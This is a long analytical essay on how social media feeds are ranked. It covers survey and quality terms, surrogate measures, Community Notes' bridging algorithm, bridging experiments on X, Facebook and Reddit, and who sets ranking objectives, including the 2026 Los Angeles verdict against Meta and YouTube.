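This assumes accurate predictions, but real ones are weak. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. A weak model gives most posts similar predictions. If it predicted 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, B would overtake A only at a weight above 5.2, and a platform using a weight of 2 would still show the quarrel first.

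A model can predict answers well and still reach a correlation of only 0.2, because answers also depend on mood and chance. If the true probability of a favourable answer typically differed from one half by only 0.1, a model that predicted every probability exactly would reach a correlation of 0.2. Weak predictions can also be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would say a post was worth their time to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

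Errors that all run in one direction are a bigger problem. The models that predict survey answers learn partly from engagement, so if people click on quarrels more than they value them, the predictions may overrate quarrels. Surveys about single posts also don't measure the quality of the feed as a whole. Partnership on AI points out that ten articles about the same politician may each be worthwhile and still make a poor feed.

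### Do quality scores pay off later?

A quality score rates a post regardless of who views it. The score may come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings or a simple rule. For example, Facebook has used a measure of how much traffic a website attracts on its own, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice.

Giving weight to quality usually lowers engagement at first. Facebook measured the later effect by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. Switching off the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to carry advertisements, made the most difference. After a month this group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years it was less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a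 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

YouTube had a similar experience. In 2015 it noticed that sensational, tabloid-style videos were appearing on people's home pages. When it demoted them, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. In its own later account, YouTube reported a 0.5% gain over two and a half months and did not mention the initial drop.

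Both cases suggest that people slowly tire of low-quality posts, as Google's searchers tired of poor advertisements. The evidence is weak, because neither company published margins of error and outsiders don't know how many other quality terms they tried without such a recovery. Staff are also more likely to retell a story in which the responsible choice turned out to be profitable. Still, two reversals are enough to show that judging a quality term by a test of one or two weeks is unsafe.

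Companies disagree about how attractive low-quality material is. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts the closer the posts come to breaking the rules, even when people say afterwards that they don't like them. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and notes that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than videos saying it is round. But YouTube had already been demoting borderline videos for about two years when it said this, so their low view counts don't show how they would do without the penalty.

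### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked Meta users about retention directly. The survey asked people watching a video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one on their screen. The question appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and drew 63,708 answers from 18 countries. They asked other users whether a video had been worth their time or had matched their interests.

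The researchers then predicted whether each person would come back the next day, with and without the survey answers:

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, plus worth of time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| The same, plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

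Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict its answers and used the predictions to adjust each video's ranking score. A video got a fixed bonus if its predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76, and a penalty if the chance was below 0.38. The penalty grew as the chance fell. Scores between the two thresholds did not change. The researchers set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the videos below it would have drawn an unfavourable answer, so about 40% of the penalised videos would not have.

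In a 14-day test, the new ranking had these effects:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper calls these figures percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but only a percentage makes sense for sessions per user.

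A five-point gain in predicting who returns led to about three extra sessions in every 10,000. One likely reason is that the answers describe people as much as posts. Someone who opens the app every morning may say that she will return regardless of what she has just watched, so showing her more videos of that kind will not bring her back more often. Reports and "not interested" feedback fell by more, which suggests that people saw fewer unwelcome videos. Those drops are less surprising, because the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish any longer-run value to users from next-day returns and a two-week test.

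### Predicting the long run

No company can wait two years before every launch, so analysts can use surrogate measures, which are short-term results that predict a long-term one. They estimate how early changes related to the eventual effect in past experiments that ran long enough to show it, then apply that relationship to new tests. Google's model of what searchers learn about advertisements works this way.

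Suppose that in past experiments, the long-run change in activity was about half the early change in impressions. The 0.4% rise among Facebook users with fewer quality terms would then predict a long-run gain of 0.2%, when the true result was a loss. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts had also surveyed people and fitted this formula:

long-run change in activity = 0.5 × change in impressions + 0.8 × change in satisfaction

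If satisfaction had dropped by 0.5%, the formula would predict 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2%, which has the right sign.

A surrogate fails in this way when a change affects the long-run outcome through something the early measures miss. For instance, impression counts do not measure growing distrust of headlines. Extra measures help only if they capture the missed factor.

It can also fail if analysts estimate the relationship from differences between people rather than from experiments, since people who comment a lot differ from others in many ways. Even a relationship estimated from good experiments may not hold for a new kind of change. For example, a formula based on experiments that changed the order of videos might give the wrong answer for autoplay.

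Using the surrogate to choose what to launch adds a further error, another instance of Goodhart's law. If a company tests a hundred changes and keeps the five with the best predictions, it will favour those whose long-run effects the formula overstates. The only real check is to leave some users on the old version for a year or more and compare the measured effect with the forecast. A company could do this for a few launches a year to learn how often its surrogate predicts a benefit when the effect is harmful, or the reverse.

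### Terms, limits and launch tests

A platform that has a usable measure of some good can build it into decisions in several ways:

| Form | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted term | Add 2 × the predicted chance that a user calls the post worthwhile | Goods that a model can predict for each post | Enough engagement can outweigh it |
| Limit | Exclude posts with a predicted chance below 0.40 | Outcomes that no amount of engagement would justify | It gives no credit for doing better than the limit |
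| Launch test | Reject any change that lowers satisfaction in an experiment | Goods that appear only over whole visits or months | It misses small or slow losses |

With accurate predictions and a survey weight of 2, the quarrel scores 1.40 and the guide 1.88, so the guide ranks first. But if the quarrel becomes nastier and its comment probability triples to 0.15, its score rises to 2.40 and it ranks first again. The limit would still exclude the quarrel if the prediction was right, but a weak model that predicted 0.50 for the quarrel would let it through.

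Some limits apply to totals instead of single posts. YouTube, for example, aims to keep views of borderline videos that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. Such a limit resembles a weighted term, because engineers could usually find a penalty that would produce the same feed today. But if borderline videos become more engaging, a fixed penalty lets more of them through, whereas staying under a limit requires engineers to raise the penalty.

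Limits also suit harms that come from repetition, where showing an item once does little damage. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that YouTube learned from survey answers that people were seeing the same recommendation too often, and that its engineers tested hard limits on repeats.

Of these forms, only launch tests can account for broad goods such as well-being, which nobody can trace to a single post. But the effects are hard to detect because they are small. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) within six months. By the usual sample-size formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 to detect 0.01 SD, which only a large platform could collect.

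Small losses can therefore accumulate. If twenty launches each lower well-being by 0.01 SD and the company's tests can reliably detect only losses of 0.05 SD or more, most or all of the launches will probably pass. Together, they would lower well-being by 0.2 SD, more than twice the benefit people got from leaving Facebook in the deactivation studies. Comparing users with a holdout group that received none of the changes would make the total loss easy to detect.

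It also helps to measure something narrower than general well-being. One platform at the workshop could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very hard to raise teenagers' well-being. When Instagram hid like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but well-being did not change.

### Does higher retention mean that users are better off?

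Almost all of this long-run evidence concerns activity or return visits. One could object that retention is itself a proxy, and that compulsive products also retain users. People may come back every day out of habit or because their friends do.

The Meta study strengthens this objection. Asking people whether a video was worth their time, the question closest to what they value, did not improve predictions of who would return. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention will drop that question and keep the one about how likely users are to return, to which a compulsive user can honestly answer "very likely". Its survey would then measure the same proxy again. Cunningham and colleagues say that several platforms have found at least one survey model that correlates with long-term retention, but that other survey models do not, and that they know of no clear public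 evidence on this.

I think the objection is right that retention is a poor check on compulsive use, but it goes too far if it treats retention as worthless. Retention is still useful for detecting what disappoints people. Facebook's users became less active when they got more clickbait, so a company that waited for the two-year result would have had a commercial reason to remove the clickbait.

The test suggested earlier, which combines randomly assigned rankings with voluntary time limits, could show how much this objection matters if one of the rankings gave surveys a large weight. If that weight raised retention and people also set looser limits, the extra visits would probably be worthwhile. If retention rose while people set stricter limits, the objection would be correct.

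### Can an added term repair a feedback loop?

Lerman (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. She argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so recommenders learn mostly from those reactions, and the feedback loop between feeds and users amplifies them. In her view, this loop causes instability, inequality and loss of diversity, so adding terms to an engagement objective cannot prevent them. She calls for constraints on the loop itself.

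Her best evidence of such effects is MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. The researchers ran several separate copies of the experiment, and the same song could be a hit in one and a failure in another. A few songs took most of the downloads. The researchers also measured each song's quality in a group without such rankings, and found that it poorly predicted the song's success.

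MusicLab shows that popularity ranking can produce large differences out of luck, but it did not test whether an added term would help. A simple model suggests that it can. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%. Now add a term for quality, which is the same for both songs:

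chance of choosing song 1 = 0.9 × its share of downloads + 0.1 × 0.5

The shares now drift towards 50% each, although slowly. The added term works because it brings in information that past popularity has not affected.

But the result depends on the strength of the feedback loop. If listeners favour the leader more heavily, so that the popularity term depends on the square of each song's downloads, the quality term must make up more than half of the formula. Otherwise, one song gets ahead by luck and stays there. A small correction to an engagement formula might fail for the same reason, which partly supports Lerman's position.

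Platforms usually survey people about posts that the ranking has already selected, so the ranking partly shapes the answers. Also asking about randomly chosen posts would make the survey term more independent of the ranking. Similarly, in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender that took account of users' original tastes stopped exploiting changes in them, although engagement fell.

Lerman's paper is conceptual and presents no new data, and its conclusion is more absolute than some of the discussion before it. For example, she recommends surveys of people's considered preferences and cites a field experiment in which new ranking objectives modestly reduced polarisation without a large loss of engagement. She does not specify which constraints would work, but plausible candidates include reserving some places in the feed for random posts, hiding popularity counts and retraining models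 less often.

MusicLab's design could test, on a feed, Lerman's claim that a better formula is not enough. Researchers would divide users into many separate communities that start with the same posts. Some communities would have ordinary engagement ranking, some would have ranking with large survey and quality terms, and some would have one of the constraints. After several months, the researchers would measure how far apart the communities in each group had drifted and how varied their feeds still were. The results would support Lerman's claim if the added terms made little difference and the constraints made a large one.

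## Can a feed favour what opposed groups both value?

The political channel with more than 30 likes for every dislike probably owed its high score partly to an audience that already agreed with it. Bridging is meant to correct for this by favouring items that win approval from people in normally opposed groups, so further praise from the same side adds little. It is best known as a way to choose which notes to display under posts, and researchers have begun to test related ideas on whole feeds.

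### How Community Notes measures agreement

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts that might mislead people, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X explains that a note appears publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which the company announced in March 2025 as an alternative to outside fact-checkers.

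Nobody tells X's system which side a volunteer is on. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm works this out from votes alone, by finding the line of disagreement that best explains why people vote differently. It fits this formula to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
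| Overall mean | How favourably people rate notes in general |
| Rater intercept | How generous this rater is |
| Note intercept | How helpful people find the note, apart from their viewpoint and generosity |
| Rater factor | The rater's position on the main line of disagreement |
| Note factor | Which side the note appeals to, and how strongly |

The method comes from recommender systems. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) recounts that the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, made it famous. A film recommender needs the product of the two factors because that product shows what suits a particular person. Community Notes uses the product to account for one-sided enthusiasm, then judges the note by its intercept, which is the same for everyone.

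In an invented example, 100 people rate two notes. Ninety are in camp A, with a rater factor of +1, and ten are in camp B, with a rater factor of −1. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is 0.3, and all the rater intercepts are zero.

| Note | "Helpful" votes in camp A | "Helpful" votes in camp B | Total | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
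| One-sided | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shared | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.6 |

For the one-sided note, the formula has to predict 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B:

0.3 + intercept + factor = 1

0.3 + intercept − factor = 0

The solution is an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.5. For the shared note, approval is 0.9 in both camps, so the factor is zero and the intercept is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A simple vote count would have produced a tie.

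A note becomes public if its intercept is at least 0.40. It is labelled "not helpful" if the intercept is −0.08 or below, and needs more ratings if the intercept is in between. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm under the programme's original name, set these thresholds, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses them to reproduce X's core model. X would therefore publish the shared note and withhold the one-sided one.

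*Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the threshold as a guarantee of sufficiently high predicted ratings in both camps, but a note can pass without a majority in both. In the simplified example, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.3, and a note passes when that average reaches 70%. If everyone in camp A likes a note, 40% of camp B is enough. The real algorithm is somewhat stricter because it also penalises large values when it fits the formula, and the penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors. A note therefore tends to get a lower intercept when viewpoint could explain its votes.

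### Accuracy, delay and coverage

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter's own researchers found in 2022 that the notes this method selected were better at correcting false information and that people rated them more helpful. Twitter was assessing its own product, so the finding needs outside support, and some exists. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, cites research suggesting that public notes tend to be accurate, at least in some domains.

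That evidence covers only the notes that pass, so it doesn't show that accurate notes pass. Suppose 95% of camp A but only 20% of camp B approve of a correct note about a vaccine. Its intercept in the simplified example is 0.575 − 0.3 = 0.275, which is too low for the note to be shown to readers. Posts on the most divisive subjects are therefore the least likely to get a public note, although they may need one most.

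A reader may well trust a note more if she knows that people on her own side approved it, but a high accuracy rate can't show that she does, since she may never check whether notes are accurate.

The voting also takes time. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* followed one note that became public about three hours after someone proposed it, and many people may have seen the post by then. Coverage depends on volunteers. By October 2024 they had proposed about 1.28 million notes and rated each one about 60 times on average, but those notes covered only 738,000 posts, a small fraction of what people post on X.

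A feed has to rank every post, usually before both sides have had time to vote on it, so it could use engagement from a politically mixed audience instead of votes. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have built measures of this kind, and that staff commonly find that these measures rise with quality. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience were of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. They contained more helpful and respectful language, for example. But this correlation doesn't show how changing the ranking affects people's attitudes.

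### Ten days with less hostility

Piccardi and colleagues tested a simpler change on X, moving hostile political posts down the feed. They published the experiment in *Science* in 2025, after a 2024 preprint titled *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024 they recruited American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, and 1,256 of them finished the study.

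A browser extension sent each person's feed to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The model flagged posts with at least four of these features, and the flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down one group's feeds and added flagged posts to another's. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

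| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

People shown fewer hostile posts also felt about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale while using the feed, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

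This is good evidence that a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, an effect the experiments with chronological feeds had not found. The size of the effect is much less certain, since both intervals nearly reach zero. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that two degrees is meaningful because it roughly equals three years of natural change. That comparison depends as much on how slowly national averages move as on the strength of the treatment. The researchers measured warmth only up to the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

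The preprint reports no significant effect on engagement, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a drop in likes of about 16% from chance. People liked 4.15% of posts when shown fewer hostile ones, compared with 4.96% in the control group. A company would reject a change that really reduced likes by that much.

Moving hostile posts down is also not quite bridging. A calm post that only one party likes would keep its place.

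### Five redesigned feeds over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues reported in March 2026, was larger, longer and closer to the original idea. The researchers chose three rankings through a peer-reviewed competition and picked two more themselves. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five rankings to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American adults who used these sites on a computer. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 who kept the platforms' usual rankings.

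The table shows effects in standard deviations (SD). The experience index measures whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful there, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show, for example, reasoning, compassion or curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 |
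| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds posts from reliable outlets of varied leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* |
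| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Polarisation fell in every group, but the drop was statistically significant in only two. The overall drop was very small, at 0.027 SD. The average gap in warmth between the parties, about 40 degrees out of 100, shrank by 1.5 degrees, which on its own was not significant at the 5% level. General trust in other people rose significantly, by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change measurably.

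The two rankings that made people's experience significantly worse both inserted posts from accounts they did not follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and challenges to one's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the inserted posts may have displaced posts people valued. Add News had the largest effect on polarisation and the worst effect on experience, so a platform that judged it by user surveys alone would drop it.

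Diverse Approval was the closest of the five to Community Notes, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. But the researchers used a language model to predict how valuable and engaging the average supporter of each party would find a post, rather than having Republicans and Democrats vote, and they did not systematically check the predictions. The margin of error also includes an effect as large as that of the two successful rankings. The trial therefore leaves open whether real approval from both sides would work better.

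### Time on each platform

The effects on use are harder to interpret than the headline suggests. The next table shows the change in minutes per day on a computer.

| Ranking | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
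| Add News | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together, as reported | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

Stray and colleagues call these effects small and conclude that bridging need not conflict with a business built on engagement. The effects are small in minutes, but participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X. The changes are therefore about −7% on Facebook, −11% on Reddit and +11% on X, which are very large by the industry's standards. The rise on X suggests that its ranking was not already maximising time spent, since changing a ranking that did so could only reduce it. However, the extension did not record phone use, so some of the added minutes may have moved from phones to computers.

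The last row also needs caution, because the simple average of the five estimates for X is +0.13, less than half the reported +0.32. The paper's separate results for the first two rankings combined match its figures for "all five" almost exactly, on every platform and for both time and engagement. Those two rankings started about a month before the others, and the statistical method may in effect have compared only them with the control group. The reported totals for time are therefore best read as results for two of the five rankings.

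### Would a change for everyone do more?

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, and not only because of creators. The extension could not reach phones, and people who become less polarised should share less polarising material.

The argument about phones is the easiest to check. Participants had to report doing at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of use that the ranking covers, covering phones as well would multiply it by at most about 3.3, even for someone at that minimum. Applying that multiplier to everyone would raise the effect from 0.027 SD to 0.09 SD, or from 1.5 degrees to about 5. The true multiplier is probably lower, since many participants must have used computers more than the minimum. Covering phones could therefore raise the effect from very small to small.

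Any further effect depends on other users and on creators, neither of which this experiment could measure. Creators might well become more constructive if insults were no longer rewarded, as the researchers hope. They might also learn to imitate whatever the classifiers reward, for instance by opening a partisan attack with a touching personal story, which in Immorlica and colleagues' terms would be a new trick rather than better quality.

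The effect probably won't grow much with time alone. The researchers say that users generally adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so six months was probably long enough for the effect to settle. They point out that other methods of reducing partisan hostility shift the thermometer by 5.4 points on average, but mostly through single sessions whose effects may fade, whereas a ranking can run indefinitely for millions of people. A lasting shift of one or two points could be worth having if it had few drawbacks. Until someone tests such a ranking on whole communities, the measured effect is the better guide to what it would achieve.

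### Does bridging favour the middle?

The formula requires a note to be acceptable to both sides but not to be moderate, despite the common objection that bridging rewards bland compromise. A note saying that a photograph of a riot comes from another country may completely embarrass one party, but that party's supporters may still agree that the note is true.

The objection is stronger when one side is wrong and will not accept a correction, as with the vaccine note. Bridging would suit a dispute like the one in Germano and colleagues' model, where the truth lies between the two camps. In other disputes, selecting what both sides accept may leave out something true. One can reply that the absence of a note does not mean the post has been judged accurate, and that a platform can keep other checks for such cases. This reply is weaker for a platform that has replaced professional fact-checking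 with notes.

X also allows for only one line of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines*, it does so to avoid reading too much into limited data, and expects to add more lines as the data grow. If the main division is between political parties, a note can pass because both parties' supporters like it, even if most people in a small religious minority find it false. The model would treat their objections as unrelated individual votes, because it has no separate way to represent their viewpoint.

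### Does it hide justified conflict?

People who have suffered an injustice often have to make others uncomfortable before anything changes. A ranking that requires approval from everyone, including those who benefit from the injustice, could bury the victims' complaints. Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make conflict constructive, not to remove it or force people to agree.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranks posts with a formula that adds 1/6 of a post's score for each constructive quality, including reasoning and personal stories. It subtracts 1/18 of the score for moral outrage and 1/8 of the score for insult. If each quality is either fully present or absent, a furious but reasoned account of how the police mistreated the writer scores 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/18, or about 0.28. An outraged insult with no reasons scores −1/18 − 1/8, or about −0.18. Anger alone is therefore unlikely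 to give a well-argued complaint a low score, though the formula favours people with the time and skill to argue well.

Diverse Approval is more open to the objection. It replaced any political post in the feed, even one from a friend, with a post that had to appeal to both parties. A platform could reduce this problem by applying bridging only to recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. People would then still hear about the causes they had chosen to follow.

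### Can organised groups game it?

The *Columbia Journalism Review* note that took three hours to appear corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The account that had posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note was no longer public. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused this, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

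Bridging makes some manipulation harder. A thousand new supporters in camp A would not help the one-sided note in the example above, because camp A already approves of it unanimously. According to *Gaming Consensus*, X also guards against manipulation by looking for groups of raters who act together, trying to predict which notes will change status, and waiting for more ratings before it settles the status of a note that seems helpful.

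It is easier to hide a note than to publish one, though. In the simplified example, nine new hostile raters in camp B would cut that camp's approval of the shared note to 47%. The note's intercept would fall to 0.39, just below the threshold, even though 90 of the 109 raters found it helpful. Seven new favourable raters in camp B could get the one-sided note published, but its supporters would first have to build up a record of voting like their opponents, whereas people who want to hide a note can vote according to their own views.

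## Who can set the objective: users, companies, courts or regulators?

Only someone who controls the value function, the formula that ranks posts, can change the order of a whole feed, although a few organised volunteers can hide a note under one post. Survey terms, quality scores and bridging have no effect until someone adds them to that formula with enough weight. At most platforms, company staff make this decision, but users, the groups a feed affects, courts and regulators could each take over part of it.

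### Users

A user knows things about herself that no platform can record, for instance that she opened the app only to ask a friend about Saturday. Most platforms let her mute accounts, press "not interested" or switch to a chronological feed. These controls give her limited power, because pressing a button adds data to a system that is still optimized for the company's goal.

Many people also ignore the controls they are given. Stray, Halevy and colleagues' survey of human values in recommenders lists designing controls that people actually use as an open problem. Most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the ranked feed, although they could have switched to a chronological one. They may have preferred it, or never thought about the choice. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most people kept the time limits that researchers had helped them set. Low take-up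 is therefore poor evidence that people don't want control, because take-up depends so much on how they come across the setting.

A more ambitious idea is to let outsiders do the ranking. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, allows anyone to publish a feed and any user to subscribe to it, so a birdwatching club or a newspaper can decide which posts its subscribers see first. Advocates call such services middleware. Users can choose a provider they trust without having to understand ranking weights. They can also drop a bad ranking without losing contact with their friends, which would loosen the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

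Somebody has to pay for a third-party feed, and the operator of one funded by advertising has the usual incentive to keep people scrolling. A feed that ranks friends' posts also needs access to those posts, which the friends have not agreed to share with the feed's operator. Users also choose only for themselves, and no better design can remove that objection. A man who subscribes to a feed of rumours about a local minority may be delighted with it, but the people the rumours are about have no control over what it shows him.

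### Companies

The company has the data and the engineers, and it can test a change within weeks. It also has a claim to editorial freedom. Few people want a government to choose a newspaper's front page, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court treated a platform's content moderation choices as protected expression. A company can also pursue goals that users would not pick, such as showing them some reliable news.

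A company's interests differ from those of its users because it earns money from their time, while they bear the loss of concentration. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which concluded New Mexico's trial of Meta, contains unusually direct evidence of this. In an internal presentation from May 2020, Meta staff drew arrows from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Internal research from June 2023 found that teenagers had worse experiences than adults with harmful material and conduct, and that engagement terms had an especially large influence on the ranking of teenagers' feeds. The state's lawyers picked these documents to win a case, so the documents are not a fair sample of what Meta's staff think, but they show that people inside the company understood the trade-off.

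Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for the state, told the court that Meta could optimise for something else. It could aim at educational goals, ask users more often what they value, rely less on signals from impulsive behaviour, and measure value over longer periods. He said the system gets better at whatever metric its developers choose.

Even a well-meaning executive would have to compete with rivals for users. According to a 2024 Pew survey cited in the court's findings, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram. If Instagram alone became less gripping, many of its young users could switch to another app they already use. The case for leaving the decision to companies therefore weakens as competition increases, because even a company that wants a better objective may not be able to withstand the loss of users.

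### Affected groups

Another open problem that Stray and colleagues list is how users, creators, non-users and others could decide together what a recommender should value and how to trade those values off. Such a process would give non-users a say, which neither user controls nor companies give them. For example, a platform might gather a random sample of citizens, along with creators and teachers, and ask them how much satisfaction a recommender should sacrifice for a given gain in accuracy.

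Even a fair process may not have a clear result. Suppose that three groups of equal size rank three possible priorities for a feed:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Satisfaction | Accuracy | Reach for small creators |
| Creators | Reach for small creators | Satisfaction | Accuracy |
| Non-users | Accuracy | Reach for small creators | Satisfaction |

Two groups out of three prefer satisfaction to accuracy, two prefer accuracy to reach, and two prefer reach to satisfaction. If the groups vote on one pair and then vote between the winner and the remaining priority, any of the three can win, depending on which pair comes first. Whoever sets the order of the votes, probably the platform, may in effect choose the objective. This problem, known as the Condorcet paradox, doesn't arise for every set of preferences.

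In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman try to avoid such contests by asking about values instead of positions. They interviewed people about what they pay attention to when making a choice they find meaningful. Other participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation had become wiser. These judgments link the values into a graph, with the values that most people consider wiser at the top. In a trial with 500 Americans on divisive questions put to a chatbot, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not won.

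That result is encouraging, given that some participants in such a process will not get what they want. But the trial did not rank a feed, and it is hard to translate a value such as "noticing what would help this person next year" into the weight a ranking formula gives a comment. Participants can recommend what a platform should aim for, but they cannot make a company change its formula, so the process depends on a willing company or a law.

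### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts can make a company pay for harm caused by its design, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 obstructed such claims for years. Under the statute, an online service must not be treated as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. Lawyers have avoided this restriction by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim about a danger that did not depend on anyone else's post. The plaintiffs argued that Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was travelling, encouraged dangerous driving when combined with the app's system of rewards.

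*K.G.M. v. Meta and Google* applied this theory to feeds. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court as Kaley, said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. As KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports, her lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately made their services addictive and knew they were harming young people. The companies replied that nobody could blame an app for complex mental health problems. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial.

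A company is negligent in this setting if it failed to take reasonable care in designing or running its product and that failure was a substantial factor in someone's injury, even if it was not the only cause. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and found that they had failed to warn users of known risks. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. That makes Meta's share $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous.

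The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The verdict does not require either company to change anything. Its influence comes from other pending cases. Hamit (2026), in *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*, reports that 3,137 cases were pending in the related federal proceedings on 3 August. If each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be about $18.8 billion. This is only an illustration, since some plaintiffs are states and school districts, and other juries may side with the companies.

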